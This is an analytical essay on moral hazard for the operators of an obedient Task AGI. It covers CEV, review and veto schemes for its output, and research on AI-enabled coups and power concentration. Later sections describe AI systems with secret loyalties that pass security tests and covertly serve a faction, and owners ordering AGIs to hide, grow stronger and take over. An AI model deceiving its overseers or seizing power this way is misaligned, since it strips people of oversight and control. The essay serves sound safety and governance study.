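# Moral hazard in Task AGI: the temptation of those who give the orders

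## What a Task AGI is and how it tempts its operators

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Safety researchers distinguish AGI designs by who decides what the machine does. A Task AGI carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope and in the effort it requires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this design a genie. A Sovereign, once running, pursues long-term goals on its own without taking orders. The operators of a Task AGI are the people whose orders it carries out, such as programmers, executives or officials. Moral hazard here means their temptation to use the AGI in ways that everyone else would consider bad.

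That use of the phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Moral hazards in AGI development* (Yudkowsky, 2016), last edited on 23 March of that year, gives the example of an AGI's directors "declaring themselves God-Emperors". Arbital's longer entry on the design, *Task-directed AGI*, calls moral hazard the design's "obvious disadvantage". That entry belongs with a list of unsolved technical problems that Yudkowsky posted on 15 March 2016, so the worry is about as old as the detailed proposal.

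Economists use "moral hazard" more narrowly. A homeowner with full fire insurance takes less care with candles, because being careful is still a bother but the homeowner no longer bears the loss if the house burns. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, trace the term to the insurance business of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They tie it to incomplete contracts, because no policy can spell out how attentive the customer must be. Paul Krugman's looser definition, which the University of Texas teaching site Ethics Unwrapped quotes, requires only that one person decides how much risk to take and another bears the loss if things go badly.

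Yudkowsky keeps the idea that somebody else bears the loss but changes most of the rest. The homeowner is careless and does not want a fire, whereas an operator who uses an AGI to seize power does so deliberately. Economists can treat the homeowner's behaviour as perfectly rational and study the lost efficiency, but Yudkowsky's definition depends on what other people would regard as bad. An AGI's operators also have no contract with the rest of humanity, unless law and social norms count as a social contract, as Parra and Winter allow. Insurers respond to moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer, for instance through a deductible. It is hard to see how that remedy would work for people whose AGI can shield them from the consequences of anything they do with it.

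### Why build one first

Yudkowsky wants a Task AGI to come first anyway, because he thinks a safe Sovereign may be out of reach for whoever builds the first AGI. A Task AGI can ask its users questions before and during a job. Its makers can try to limit its powers to what the job requires, while a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky (2017) warns in *Limited AGI* that these limits are harder to set than they look, partly because a system can often derive a specific ability from more general ones. Explaining how to do one job safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, should also be easier than explaining everything that people value. He describes the overall improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

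The case for building this easier machine relies on the idea of a pivotal act, which is an action large enough to change humanity's situation for good, such as preventing anyone from building a destructive AGI. Curing cancer does not qualify under the definition in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, because the next AI project could still kill everyone. A Task AGI that scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, because the researchers would have centuries to work on alignment while only months passed in the outside world. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* describes an immediate Task AGI as a "band-aid" that could prevent later destructive projects without solving the whole problem.

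In the longer run, Yudkowsky would hand control to a Sovereign with a goal like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AGI do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. In his March 2016 note, he gives moral hazard as one reason to want this eventually, but says a Sovereign's far harder safety problems rule it out for the first AGI. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he still measured success by whether someone could get a powerful AGI to carry out one pivotal feat of engineering.

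A Task AGI that is too weak to be worth abusing is probably also too weak to perform a pivotal act, in which case there is no point in building it. The plan therefore needs a machine that could determine the world's future on somebody's instructions.

### One order, from choice to result

Suppose the operators order their AGI to shut down every project in the world that might produce a destructive AGI. They chose the task and judged that the world will be better for it in fifty years. In the comments below *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky says that such forecasting "is up to the humans". He says the AGI implements short-term goals, and this goes well if the people who chose them have connected them correctly to long-term outcomes. The AGI draws up a plan and describes the likely consequences, the operators check it, the AGI acts, and the operators look at the results and make the next request.

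Nearly all the technical work on Task AGIs concerns what happens between the request and the results. One topic is bounded effort, which Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates with Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Even if the goal is fully met once the cauldron is 90% full, the broomstick can still cause a flood if it maximises the probability of success. That probability never quite reaches 1 (its camera might be faulty), so one more bucket always helps a little. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron lets the broomstick stop. The rule doesn't forbid plans that flood the workshop, so other safeguards have to deal with side effects.

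Low impact is one of those. A low-impact AGI would avoid large side effects in general, so its makers would not have to list every bad one. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks for a machine that people can trust to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. It should not paint everything that might conceivably be a car, leave self-replicating paint robots running afterwards, or run over pedestrians. The AGI should also have an abort button and check with the user before developing new technology or taking over new resources.

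The same operators could also order the AGI to cut off the phones, bank accounts and travel documents of the four hundred people most likely to oppose them. The task is small, has a clear end, and can be done with few side effects, which leaves less for outsiders to notice. If the AGI asks whether the operators really mean these four hundred people, they say yes. The abort button works, but nobody presses it. Every safeguard works as intended, but each one protects against an AGI that misreads an order, and the AGI has read this one correctly.

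An impact measure might not block even the worst orders. Arbital's *Low impact* proposes, as a fallback, that the AGI report all large impacts to the operators, sorted by size. That helps honest operators a good deal, but the report goes to the people who gave the order. A hard ceiling on impact would constrain them, but it would also rule out pivotal acts, whose consequences are enormous by definition. The same entry therefore looks for a way to exempt a task's intended consequences from the impact penalty. If the operators decide what counts as intended, they can exempt a bad consequence as easily as a good one.

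The technical work doesn't address this because it set out to solve a different problem. Taylor (2016), a research agenda that Yudkowsky co-wrote, is about how to keep the behaviour of increasingly autonomous systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". If that problem were completely solved, the main worry would be the operators' interests themselves.

### An AGI that predicts its orders

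Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for early work on training AI from human feedback, disputed the design in those same Arbital comments, but on practical grounds. A genie needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. Christiano argued that this soon becomes unworkable, and that the problem gets worse when the people need advice from other AI systems that are themselves waiting for human decisions. He preferred agents that predict what a person would say if asked.

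To make the comparison clear, Christiano described a "pseudo-genie", which is based on a genie that behaves safely when people are involved. Wherever the original genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with some small probability. Otherwise it predicts the answer and acts as if it had received it. Christiano claimed that this machine fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. If the humans are sensible, an inaccurate prediction should cause a catastrophe only if it is obviously and badly wrong. Predicting that users will not order their own deaths, for example, does not require a subtle model of human values.

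Yudkowsky accepted much of the weaker claim but doubted that it would help in practice. He thought most genies worth building could not predict people reliably at the moments that matter most. People might also answer differently when they have not lived through the last 99 questions, which the machine only simulated. Small omissions can also add up. If a human would raise an objection in at least one round out of a hundred, the best guess for any given round is still that they won't raise it, but leaving it out of all hundred could be a disaster.

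The two were arguing about accuracy, and neither drew the conclusion for moral hazard, which I think the example makes fairly plain.

An AGI that accurately predicts a corrupt operator's orders will predict corrupt orders. Christiano argues that prediction errors would mostly be harmless "if the humans behave responsibly", but moral hazard is the possibility that they don't. Prediction might even make matters worse, since a person who has to type an order has a moment to be ashamed of it, and perhaps a colleague in the room. It would help if the AGI predicted what better people would order, such as the same operators with more knowledge and more time to reflect, but that is already a good part of the way to CEV.

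### How long the temptation lasts

The makers of a Sovereign also face temptation, because they could write their own wishes into its goal in place of humanity's. Yudkowsky claims they face it chiefly during development, when they are "perhaps not yet in a position of special relative power". After launch they have no more orders to give. The operators of a Task AGI face the same temptation during development and then, once they hold that power, face it again with every order they give for as long as the machine is in use.

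Some invented rates show how much this could matter. Let the chance that the people in charge abuse the AGI be 0.2% in each month of development and 1% in each month of use, with every month independent of the others. After 24 months of development and *n* months of use, the chance of at least one abuse is

1 − 0.998²⁴ × 0.99ⁿ

For a Sovereign, *n* is zero and the answer is 4.7%. For a Task AGI, it is about 48% after five years of use but only about 10% after six months. Nobody knows the real rates, and the higher rate for months of use reflects Yudkowsky's assumption that operators with a working AGI have more power to abuse. But most of the gap between 10% and 48% comes from how long the Task AGI is used.

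The weak point is the assumption that the risk stays at 1% a month. The longer operators show restraint, the more likely they are to be trustworthy, so the estimate should fall over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all groups of operators would never abuse the AGI and the other half would have a 2% chance of doing so each month. The average risk still starts at 1%, but the bad groups tend to reveal themselves early, so the risk over five years of use, not counting development, drops from 45% to 35%. A group that has behaved well for all five years then has a 77% chance of being trustworthy.

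Power may also corrupt the operators, which would raise the rate. If the rate is 1% a month in the first year and 2% after that, the five-year figure is 66%. I would also not put much weight on good behaviour in the early months. It is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, because operators may behave well only while the AGI is weak or while rivals could still stop them.

The arithmetic favours a short period of use, in which the operators perform the pivotal act and then stop. But that period could grow longer. Preventing hostile superintelligences may have to be done more than once, so the operators could have an honest reason to keep the machine running. To stop, they would also have to choose to give up the ability to get almost anything they ask for.

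### Operators who mean well

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time writer on AI safety, has extended the worry from people who do what they know others would condemn to operators who never knowingly do anything wrong. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An AI that faithfully serves its users could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, until their values no longer apply to their choices or those values give essentially random answers. It could offer options that are irresistible to some part of human motivation. If users asked it in good faith for moral advice, it could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

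Other people's AIs add to the problem because they can be trained to manipulate people. Success is easy to test by checking whether the target has been persuaded. Training an AI to defend against manipulation is harder, because it is unclear where useful information ends and manipulation begins.

People have some protection because they can reason slowly and often feel confused when their intuitions and explicit reasoning disagree. Dai grants that this may be enough against other humans much of the time, but doubts that it would hold against much stronger pressure, and points out that intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction. A defender of the Task AGI can answer that careful operators would use it for one pivotal act and leave the hard moral questions for later. That would reduce the number of occasions for error, but a few people would still have to choose the act and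 decide what harm is acceptable, relying on their unaided judgement in a situation nobody has been in before.

Operators' good character and sincerity do little to prevent this kind of failure. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai leaned towards pausing or slowing the transition to AI and using the time to work these problems out, the same answer as twelve years earlier.

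## The alternative of an autonomous AGI aimed at everyone's extrapolated wishes

One way to stop people abusing an AGI's obedience is to build an AGI that obeys nobody. Its makers would then face temptation only until launch, provided they could find a goal worth giving it. Yudkowsky proposed such a goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and later revised it in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He defines a person's volition as what they would want if they weren't making certain mistakes. For example, suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A follows his request without helping him.

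Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts with everyone now alive, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. The AGI models their minds and works out how their wishes would change if they knew more, heard more arguments and understood themselves better. Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, would choose box B if he knew the diamond was there. Someone bent on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long discussion of what revenge does to civilisations. Self-understanding matters when Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but is really acting out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The 2004 version also models how people would influence one another, since nobody grows up in isolation.

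The AGI then looks for agreement among these improved wishes, counting how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it. A mild, self-contradictory preference held by 60% of humanity could therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Under the 2004 rules, preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing something about. The AGI prevents people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everyone would want that, but leaves pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AGI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

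CEV's output is only a starting point, because humanity's extrapolated wishes could lead to CEV being replaced by a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added that it was "already obsolete". He had mixed up the starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world, and he now thought that the rules for weighing agreement belonged mainly in the description. He kept the CEV proposal and defends it at length on Arbital, although people sometimes take his remark for a retraction.

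### Why rivals might agree on it

Yudkowsky explains the motive for CEV with the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, he suggests, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and everyone since would have been bound by that choice. Telling the machine to do "what is right" would not have helped, because it needs a question whose answer it can compute. CEV supplies such a question, and a Greek who loved battle could have accepted it while expecting the answer to include battles.

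If each side expects to be proved right, a truce is supposed to be possible. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his own figure into an AI, and both would hate a compromise figure. But because each is sure of being proved right and the AI has not answered yet, they could still agree to let it weigh the evidence by the ordinary rules of probability.

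In the 2004 essay he tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to build a safe superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same machine. He would ignore "Follow the Qur'an", so advice he might accept has to be more general, such as not trusting his present opinions and including everyone in the extrapolation. The programmers then have a reason to follow that advice themselves.

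This works only on people who already suspect they might be wrong. Yudkowsky set aside anyone who simply wanted to own the world, and even for the remaining projects, he admitted he did not know whether they would have anything left to fight over.

### Looking at the answer before running it

So far, the programmers have not interfered with CEV's answer. Suppose the Greeks build CEV correctly and look at the future it would bring about before they start it. They find no glorious deaths, conclude that something has gone wrong, and fix it. But if they refuse to look on principle, and their code contains a mistake that shows up only when a superintelligence runs it, the AI turns their world into paperclips.

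The Greeks would need opposite policies in the two cases, but they would have trouble telling which case they were in, because both a broken CEV and a working one would show them a horrifying future. Yudkowsky thinks some horror is guaranteed however well things go, just as an American of 1800 would have recoiled from much of the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage.

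Yudkowsky's compromise is a single reviewer, whom he called the Last Judge in 2004. This person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, looks at the predicted outcome and answers 1 for proceed or 0 for stop. The programmers learn nothing else after a 0. On Arbital, he suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. This drastic measure would prevent the reviewer from walking out and explaining the problem, which would tell the programmers how to change the future to suit people like themselves. Even looking may be dangerous, since the simulated future could contain things that damage the reviewer's mind.

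The reviewer still has to tell a broken future from a merely shocking one. Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt at CEV in ten has a fatal flaw, and that the reviewer rejects 90% of the flawed attempts and 30% of the sound ones. The share with a fatal flaw then falls from 10% of all attempts to about 1.6% of approved ones. That is a worthwhile reduction, but three-quarters of the rejected attempts are sound.

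Programmers who knew this would have a respectable reason to try again after a 0, and every further try gives them more say over the result. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), but warns against flipping through sixteen. His rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", but an off switch with unlimited retries lets programmers steer the outcome. Retries also weaken the check. On Arbital he notes that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

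### A veto for the builders

CEV could also work exactly as designed and return something monstrous, because that is what most people turn out to want. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In his example, 90% of humanity, with all the extra knowledge and reflection, would cheerfully choose a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. He proposes the following procedure:

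1. Extrapolate the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. Extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and let the result vote yes or no on running everyone's CEV.
3. After a no, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out whatever in people would act without any care for others if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback too.
4. After a second no, shut the AGI down safely.

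Yudkowsky tries to keep strategy out of the vote. In his proposal, the AGI deletes any worry that the extrapolated people have about the coming vote. The extrapolated contributors judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, and may not reject a tolerable one in the hope of a better one. Anyone who objects to the fallback is in an awkward position, because a person who thinks it fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally leave out that part of them.

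The veto gives the builders very little influence when measured in bits. The procedure has three possible endings, so the votes carry at most 1.6 bits, and wiser versions of the builders cast them. But this measure leaves out a good deal. Somebody has to decide who contributed and how much, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether to measure what people achieved, what anyone could have expected them to achieve, or their share of what was possible. A funder and an engineer might be rated very differently under these measures. In his example, a single no vote could also take most of the influence away from nine people in ten. And if the AGI shuts down, the builders decide what to do next, and they still know how to make a superintelligence.

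In 2004 Yudkowsky was much warier of such devices. He considered a version in which a selfish 80% outvotes a decent 20%, and thought that anyone who tampered with CEV just to make it come out "right" might as well abandon it. He relied on the Last Judge instead. The later procedure allows some of that tampering but fixes its form in advance. A veto over legalised torture is hard to object to, but people outside the project would have no vote of their own and no obvious way to confirm that the builders had programmed the vote as described.

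### Who counts, and for how much

In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano disputed that everyone would settle on giving every living person's wishes equal weight. Alice may want that rule, but Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes an AGI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol is rich and wants weight in proportion to present influence. Dennis would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. Christiano did not think any of these rules stood out enough for people to converge on it without an argument.

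If the aim is to prevent a fight, Christiano went on, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by breaking away. That is closer to Carol's rule than to Alice's. Equal weights would cut the share of influence held by nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved to about one part in eight billion. Abundance might satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the world at large, and those wishes compete for resources however much there is.

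Yudkowsky doubted his reply would satisfy Christiano, but pointed him to two new sections of the page. One covers the contributors' veto. The other defends "the people who are still alive" as a simple criterion that includes everyone in the current political process. Yudkowsky argues that if animals or the dead deserve a say, the living can give them one later, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. He adds that neither animals nor the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can withdraw their support.

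This deals fairly well with Bob and Dennis, and probably with Evelyn, but much less well with Carol. If the power to withdraw support is a reason to include people, it is also a reason to give Carol more weight than Alice. The veto would protect her from disaster if she had helped to pay for the project, but she was asking for a larger share.

Weighting everyone equally also doesn't settle how to combine conflicting wishes. Yudkowsky borrows a "parliamentary model" from Bostrom, who devised it for people torn between ethical theories. Delegates bargain, and a minority can use its limited influence on the questions it cares about most. Bargaining requires a baseline, which is what everyone gets if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, each party then has a random chance of becoming dictator.

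Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, saw what this would do if some people truly wanted others to suffer. Suppose 1% of the population would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as any other dictator's future is good. For the remaining 99%, the baseline is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand all the resources in the universe in return for not making a hell, and everyone else does better by accepting. They would really carry out the threat. If they made up only 0.5% of the population, the baseline would be worth 0.495 to the others, who would have reason to accept anything above about half of what a normal future offers. How much the cruel minority gets depends on how the bargaining divides the gains, but it has far more leverage than its numbers justify.

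In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that this flaw was more than enough reason to reject the baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. In Cederborg's example, well-meaning programmers could take the baseline from a respected philosopher and hand the future to sadists without anyone giving in to temptation, which strengthens the case for letting somebody look at the output first.

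### Too hard for a first attempt

Besides the general difficulty of making a Sovereign safe, Yudkowsky had reasons specific to CEV for not making it the goal of a first AGI. The goal refers to itself, since the AGI has to work out how people would want it to extrapolate their wishes. Even a phrase like "know more" depends on human judgement about what counts as knowing more. Yudkowsky expects that engineers would have to build an AI that can learn goals, teach it to do what it knows people mean, and only then ask it for CEV. He writes on Arbital that if AGI is at most 20 years away, it seems wiser to plan for a Task AGI and a fairly simple pivotal act. Everyone can agree in advance to try CEV after that.

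By 2022 Yudkowsky had ruled out CEV entirely as a first attempt, and he expected developers to fail even at a much easier test: getting an AGI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without causing a disaster. He may have the difficulty backwards, since "what this agent wants" may have a short mathematical definition, while "no undesirable side effects" depends on a great deal of detail about what people value. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows of a formula for human preferences that an AGI could copy. Engineers would have to infer what people want among options far beyond anything in the data, and human raters are easy to fool. He still described CEV as his attempt to define what humanity wants.

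Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is bleaker. It argues that people lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). If any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, Yudkowsky and Soares write in a passage reproduced in *IABIED Book Review*, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On that view, it hardly matters whether the builders are good or want power for themselves.

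The question of whose wishes should count has also become a side issue. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, the two men say they would feel betrayed if humanity made thinking, feeling machines and enslaved them, but add that the topic does not seem important to the book's core argument.

### Giving up the power

Full moral hazard is therefore a problem for a group that has already solved alignment. Suppose such a group's Task AGI has carried out the pivotal act. The operators are then meant to build a Sovereign, give it CEV as its goal and surrender their power to it. CEV cannot protect anyone until the Sovereign is running, so its protection comes only after the period when the operators are most tempted.

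The pivotal act also removes some of the pressure on the operators to keep their promises. Before it, a group that broke its promises had to worry about rivals with AGIs of their own. Afterwards, there may be nobody left who can hold the operators to their word. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says that people can try to set up commitments or checks and balances now, so that whoever holds the AGI later is still working on CEV, but he does not specify any.

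How much the operators would give up depends on what they want, and Christiano's point about abundance applies to them too. Operators who want health, comfort and luxury would lose almost nothing, because a superintelligence could probably supply all of that anyway. But those with firm views about how the whole future should go would drop from near-total control to one share in eight billion. People who devote their careers to changing the course of history probably have some such views.

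Defenders of the plan reply that anyone able to solve alignment has shown unusual competence and sanity, and that such people tend to see why they should not lock the future into their own opinions. This reply has some merit, since CEV would include the operators' own improved wishes and so would not ignore their values. But the people who give the orders may not be the ones who solve alignment. They could be executives or officials who were never much interested in the argument for CEV.

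Researchers could avoid the handover altogether by working out CEV before anyone built an AGI and publishing it for whoever got there first. Yudkowsky does not think there is time. Under his plan, the operators would have to work out CEV while they held power. Rushing it could be catastrophic, so responsible operators might take years or even decades. Operators who never meant to step down would also take decades and give the same reasons. Outsiders could not easily tell the two groups apart, and responsible operators could turn into the other kind without anyone deciding that they should.

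## How a small group could take power with obedient AI

Operators who decide never to step down still have to rule, and nobody has yet done that alone. Soldiers have to follow the order to clear a square, clerks have to process the arrests, and workers have to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. Even dictators depend on such people, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, and that dependence spreads power through a society. If AI could do all these jobs and were built to obey one person, that person would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

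Replacing only some of the people needed for a coup could remove most of the protection that their possible refusal provides. In a toy example, a coup fails if even one of twenty officers refuses to join, and each officer independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The probability that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient machines replace ten of the officers, the probability that the rest all go along rises to 35%, and if they replace fifteen, it rises to 59%.

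A coup can survive a few refusals. But officers watch one another, so a single refusal can spread, and so can a rumour that the plotters have already won. Obedient machines would follow orders regardless of what others did or which side seemed to be winning.

People can also resist after a coup. A general strike works because the new rulers need the strikers' labour, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI workers to make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective. The new rulers could also replace their own supporters with AI. A general who helps a president automate the army helps make generals unnecessary. Some generals will notice, but each step will probably have a respectable reason, such as keeping soldiers out of danger.

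### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. They name three risk factors.

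One way a small group could take power is with AI that is loyal to a single leader. Armed forces would probably be cautious about replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons, but fear of falling behind a rival could rush them into it. A powerful head of state could then press for machines that put the leader's commands above the law. A leader could also gain a lot of power without the army by using loyal AI in government for surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents.

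This is close to Yudkowsky's worry, because a Task AGI is designed to obey its operators. But he imagines one extraordinary machine, whereas Davidson and colleagues describe a workforce of AIs taking over existing jobs. The danger could therefore arrive earlier than he suggests, because AI could be good enough to replace a palace guard long before it could stop every other AI project in the world.

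Another risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its users, the law or society but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues compare such an AI to a human spy, and give the example of a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Many copies of an AI can share the same hidden loyalty. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a page by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes such systems spread through the economy, government and armed forces, always looking for ways to help the people they secretly serve. Officials or foreign adversaries could plant secret loyalties, but Davidson and colleagues worry most about leaders inside AI projects.

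The possibility of secret loyalty goes well beyond Yudkowsky's account of Task AGI, in which it is at least clear who gives the orders. A defence minister could officially be the operator while the machine served an executive at the company that supplied it. Secret loyalty is also a problem for his alternative, a Sovereign that carries out everyone's extrapolated wishes. A project could announce that it had built one when the machine served the project's founders. The founders would have to give in to temptation only once, and outsiders might never find out.

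The third factor, exclusive access, most closely matches Yudkowsky's original worry. A few senior people in an AI project or a government would have superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else had, and could use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues want to prevent exclusive access, but Yudkowsky's plan more or less requires it, since a group can hardly stop all later AGI projects unless it is well ahead of them.

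### What counts as extreme

Operators could seriously abuse an AGI without gaining control of everyone else. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs apply the term only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist.

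A small group could gain power by having better models than anyone else, whether its lead grows slowly, opens suddenly or comes from seizing somebody else's system. Controlling hardware could have the same effect. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Some groups would also gain more than others from the same AI. A government with a secret police force can do things with a model that its citizens can't, even if they all have access to it.

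The definition applies only if the power does harm, for example if its holders rig politics, capture most of the economy's income, rule by force or control what people can know. Entrenchment distinguishes a lasting order from an ordinary bad government. Past rulers have fallen because their generals turned on them, a rival country overtook theirs, or they died. AI could replace the generals and preserve a lead over rivals, and the values built into it could outlast the ruler.

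An operator who used an AGI to get rich and then retired would be an example of moral hazard in Yudkowsky's sense, but would not meet this definition. A junta that collapsed after three years would not meet it either. The pivotal act is harder to classify. Operators who have just prevented anyone else from building an AGI already have the power, and with no rivals left, they also have much of the entrenchment. They may have done nothing wrong so far. Whether the rest of humanity loses its say depends largely on what they do next.

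### Presidents and programmers

How likely this is depends heavily on who is in a position to try. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted under the pseudonym nonplus on 26 November 2026 and also published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

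Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main obstacle to these, according to nonplus, is the company's government, which can notice the growing threat and step in.

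These numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The model can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them better informed. The ranking of the routes probably deserves more weight than the 23%, because it rests on an argument about who can stop whom, which readers can judge for themselves.

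Recent events give it some support. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. It shows that a government can put heavy pressure on an AI company, including one trying to limit what officials may order its AI to do.

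Arbital's pages pay far more attention to programmers than to officials. The single reviewer who looks at CEV's output and the vote among the project's contributors are both arrangements within a development team, so they do little good if officials take over the machine. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, argues in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) that existing US law already seems to let the government take control of AGI as a military and national security technology. If it did, the people giving the orders might never have made the promises that the programmers made to one another. A head of government also already has an army and a police force, which programmers who wanted to rule would have to acquire.

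The balance of power between companies and states could still change. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI. The top companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI began to improve itself very quickly, one of them might pull far ahead. A government that relied on that company's systems for its defence would find it hard to threaten the company. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could strengthen state surveillance until the state became despotic, or empower private actors until the state lost its legitimacy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also lists a much calmer possible outcome, in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up with the leader, and governments cope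 without much difficulty.

### If many people own one

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he compares such a machine to a good employee, who explains how they will do an unfamiliar task before starting and shows the boss the plan before committing the company to a European division. Its makers wouldn't have to solve ethics first. They could question it as it became more capable, and shut it down and rebuild it if they disliked the answers. Yudkowsky made much the same case for a Task AGI, but Herd has systems built around language models in mind and expects them to take months or years to go from near-human to superhuman intelligence.

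Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that people who run AGI projects like power and naturally prefer their own values to a blend of everyone's. Even a weak technical argument for obedience would therefore give them an excuse to do what they already wanted.

Herd then asks what happens if nobody carries out a pivotal act. More and more people would own AGIs that can improve themselves, and any owner could order one to hide, grow stronger and take over. He thinks whoever did this first would probably win. He likens this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but nobody can risk being the one who waited.

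If twenty people own such machines and each has a 10% chance of ordering an attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Unlike the twenty officers, any of whom could stop a coup, each additional AGI owner is another person who could start a war. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several parties, which makes sense as long as those parties can stop one another from misusing them. It could backfire if each of them can attack alone. Herd notes that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine nuclear powers. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI might also survive for a time.

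One reader replied that Herd's claim that a pivotal act would be difficult conflicts with Herd's claim that the first to attack would probably win. An attacker who wins and can then prevent new AGIs from appearing has carried out a pivotal act, so the act can't have been that difficult. An attacker who can't prevent them hasn't really won, because new challengers will soon appear.

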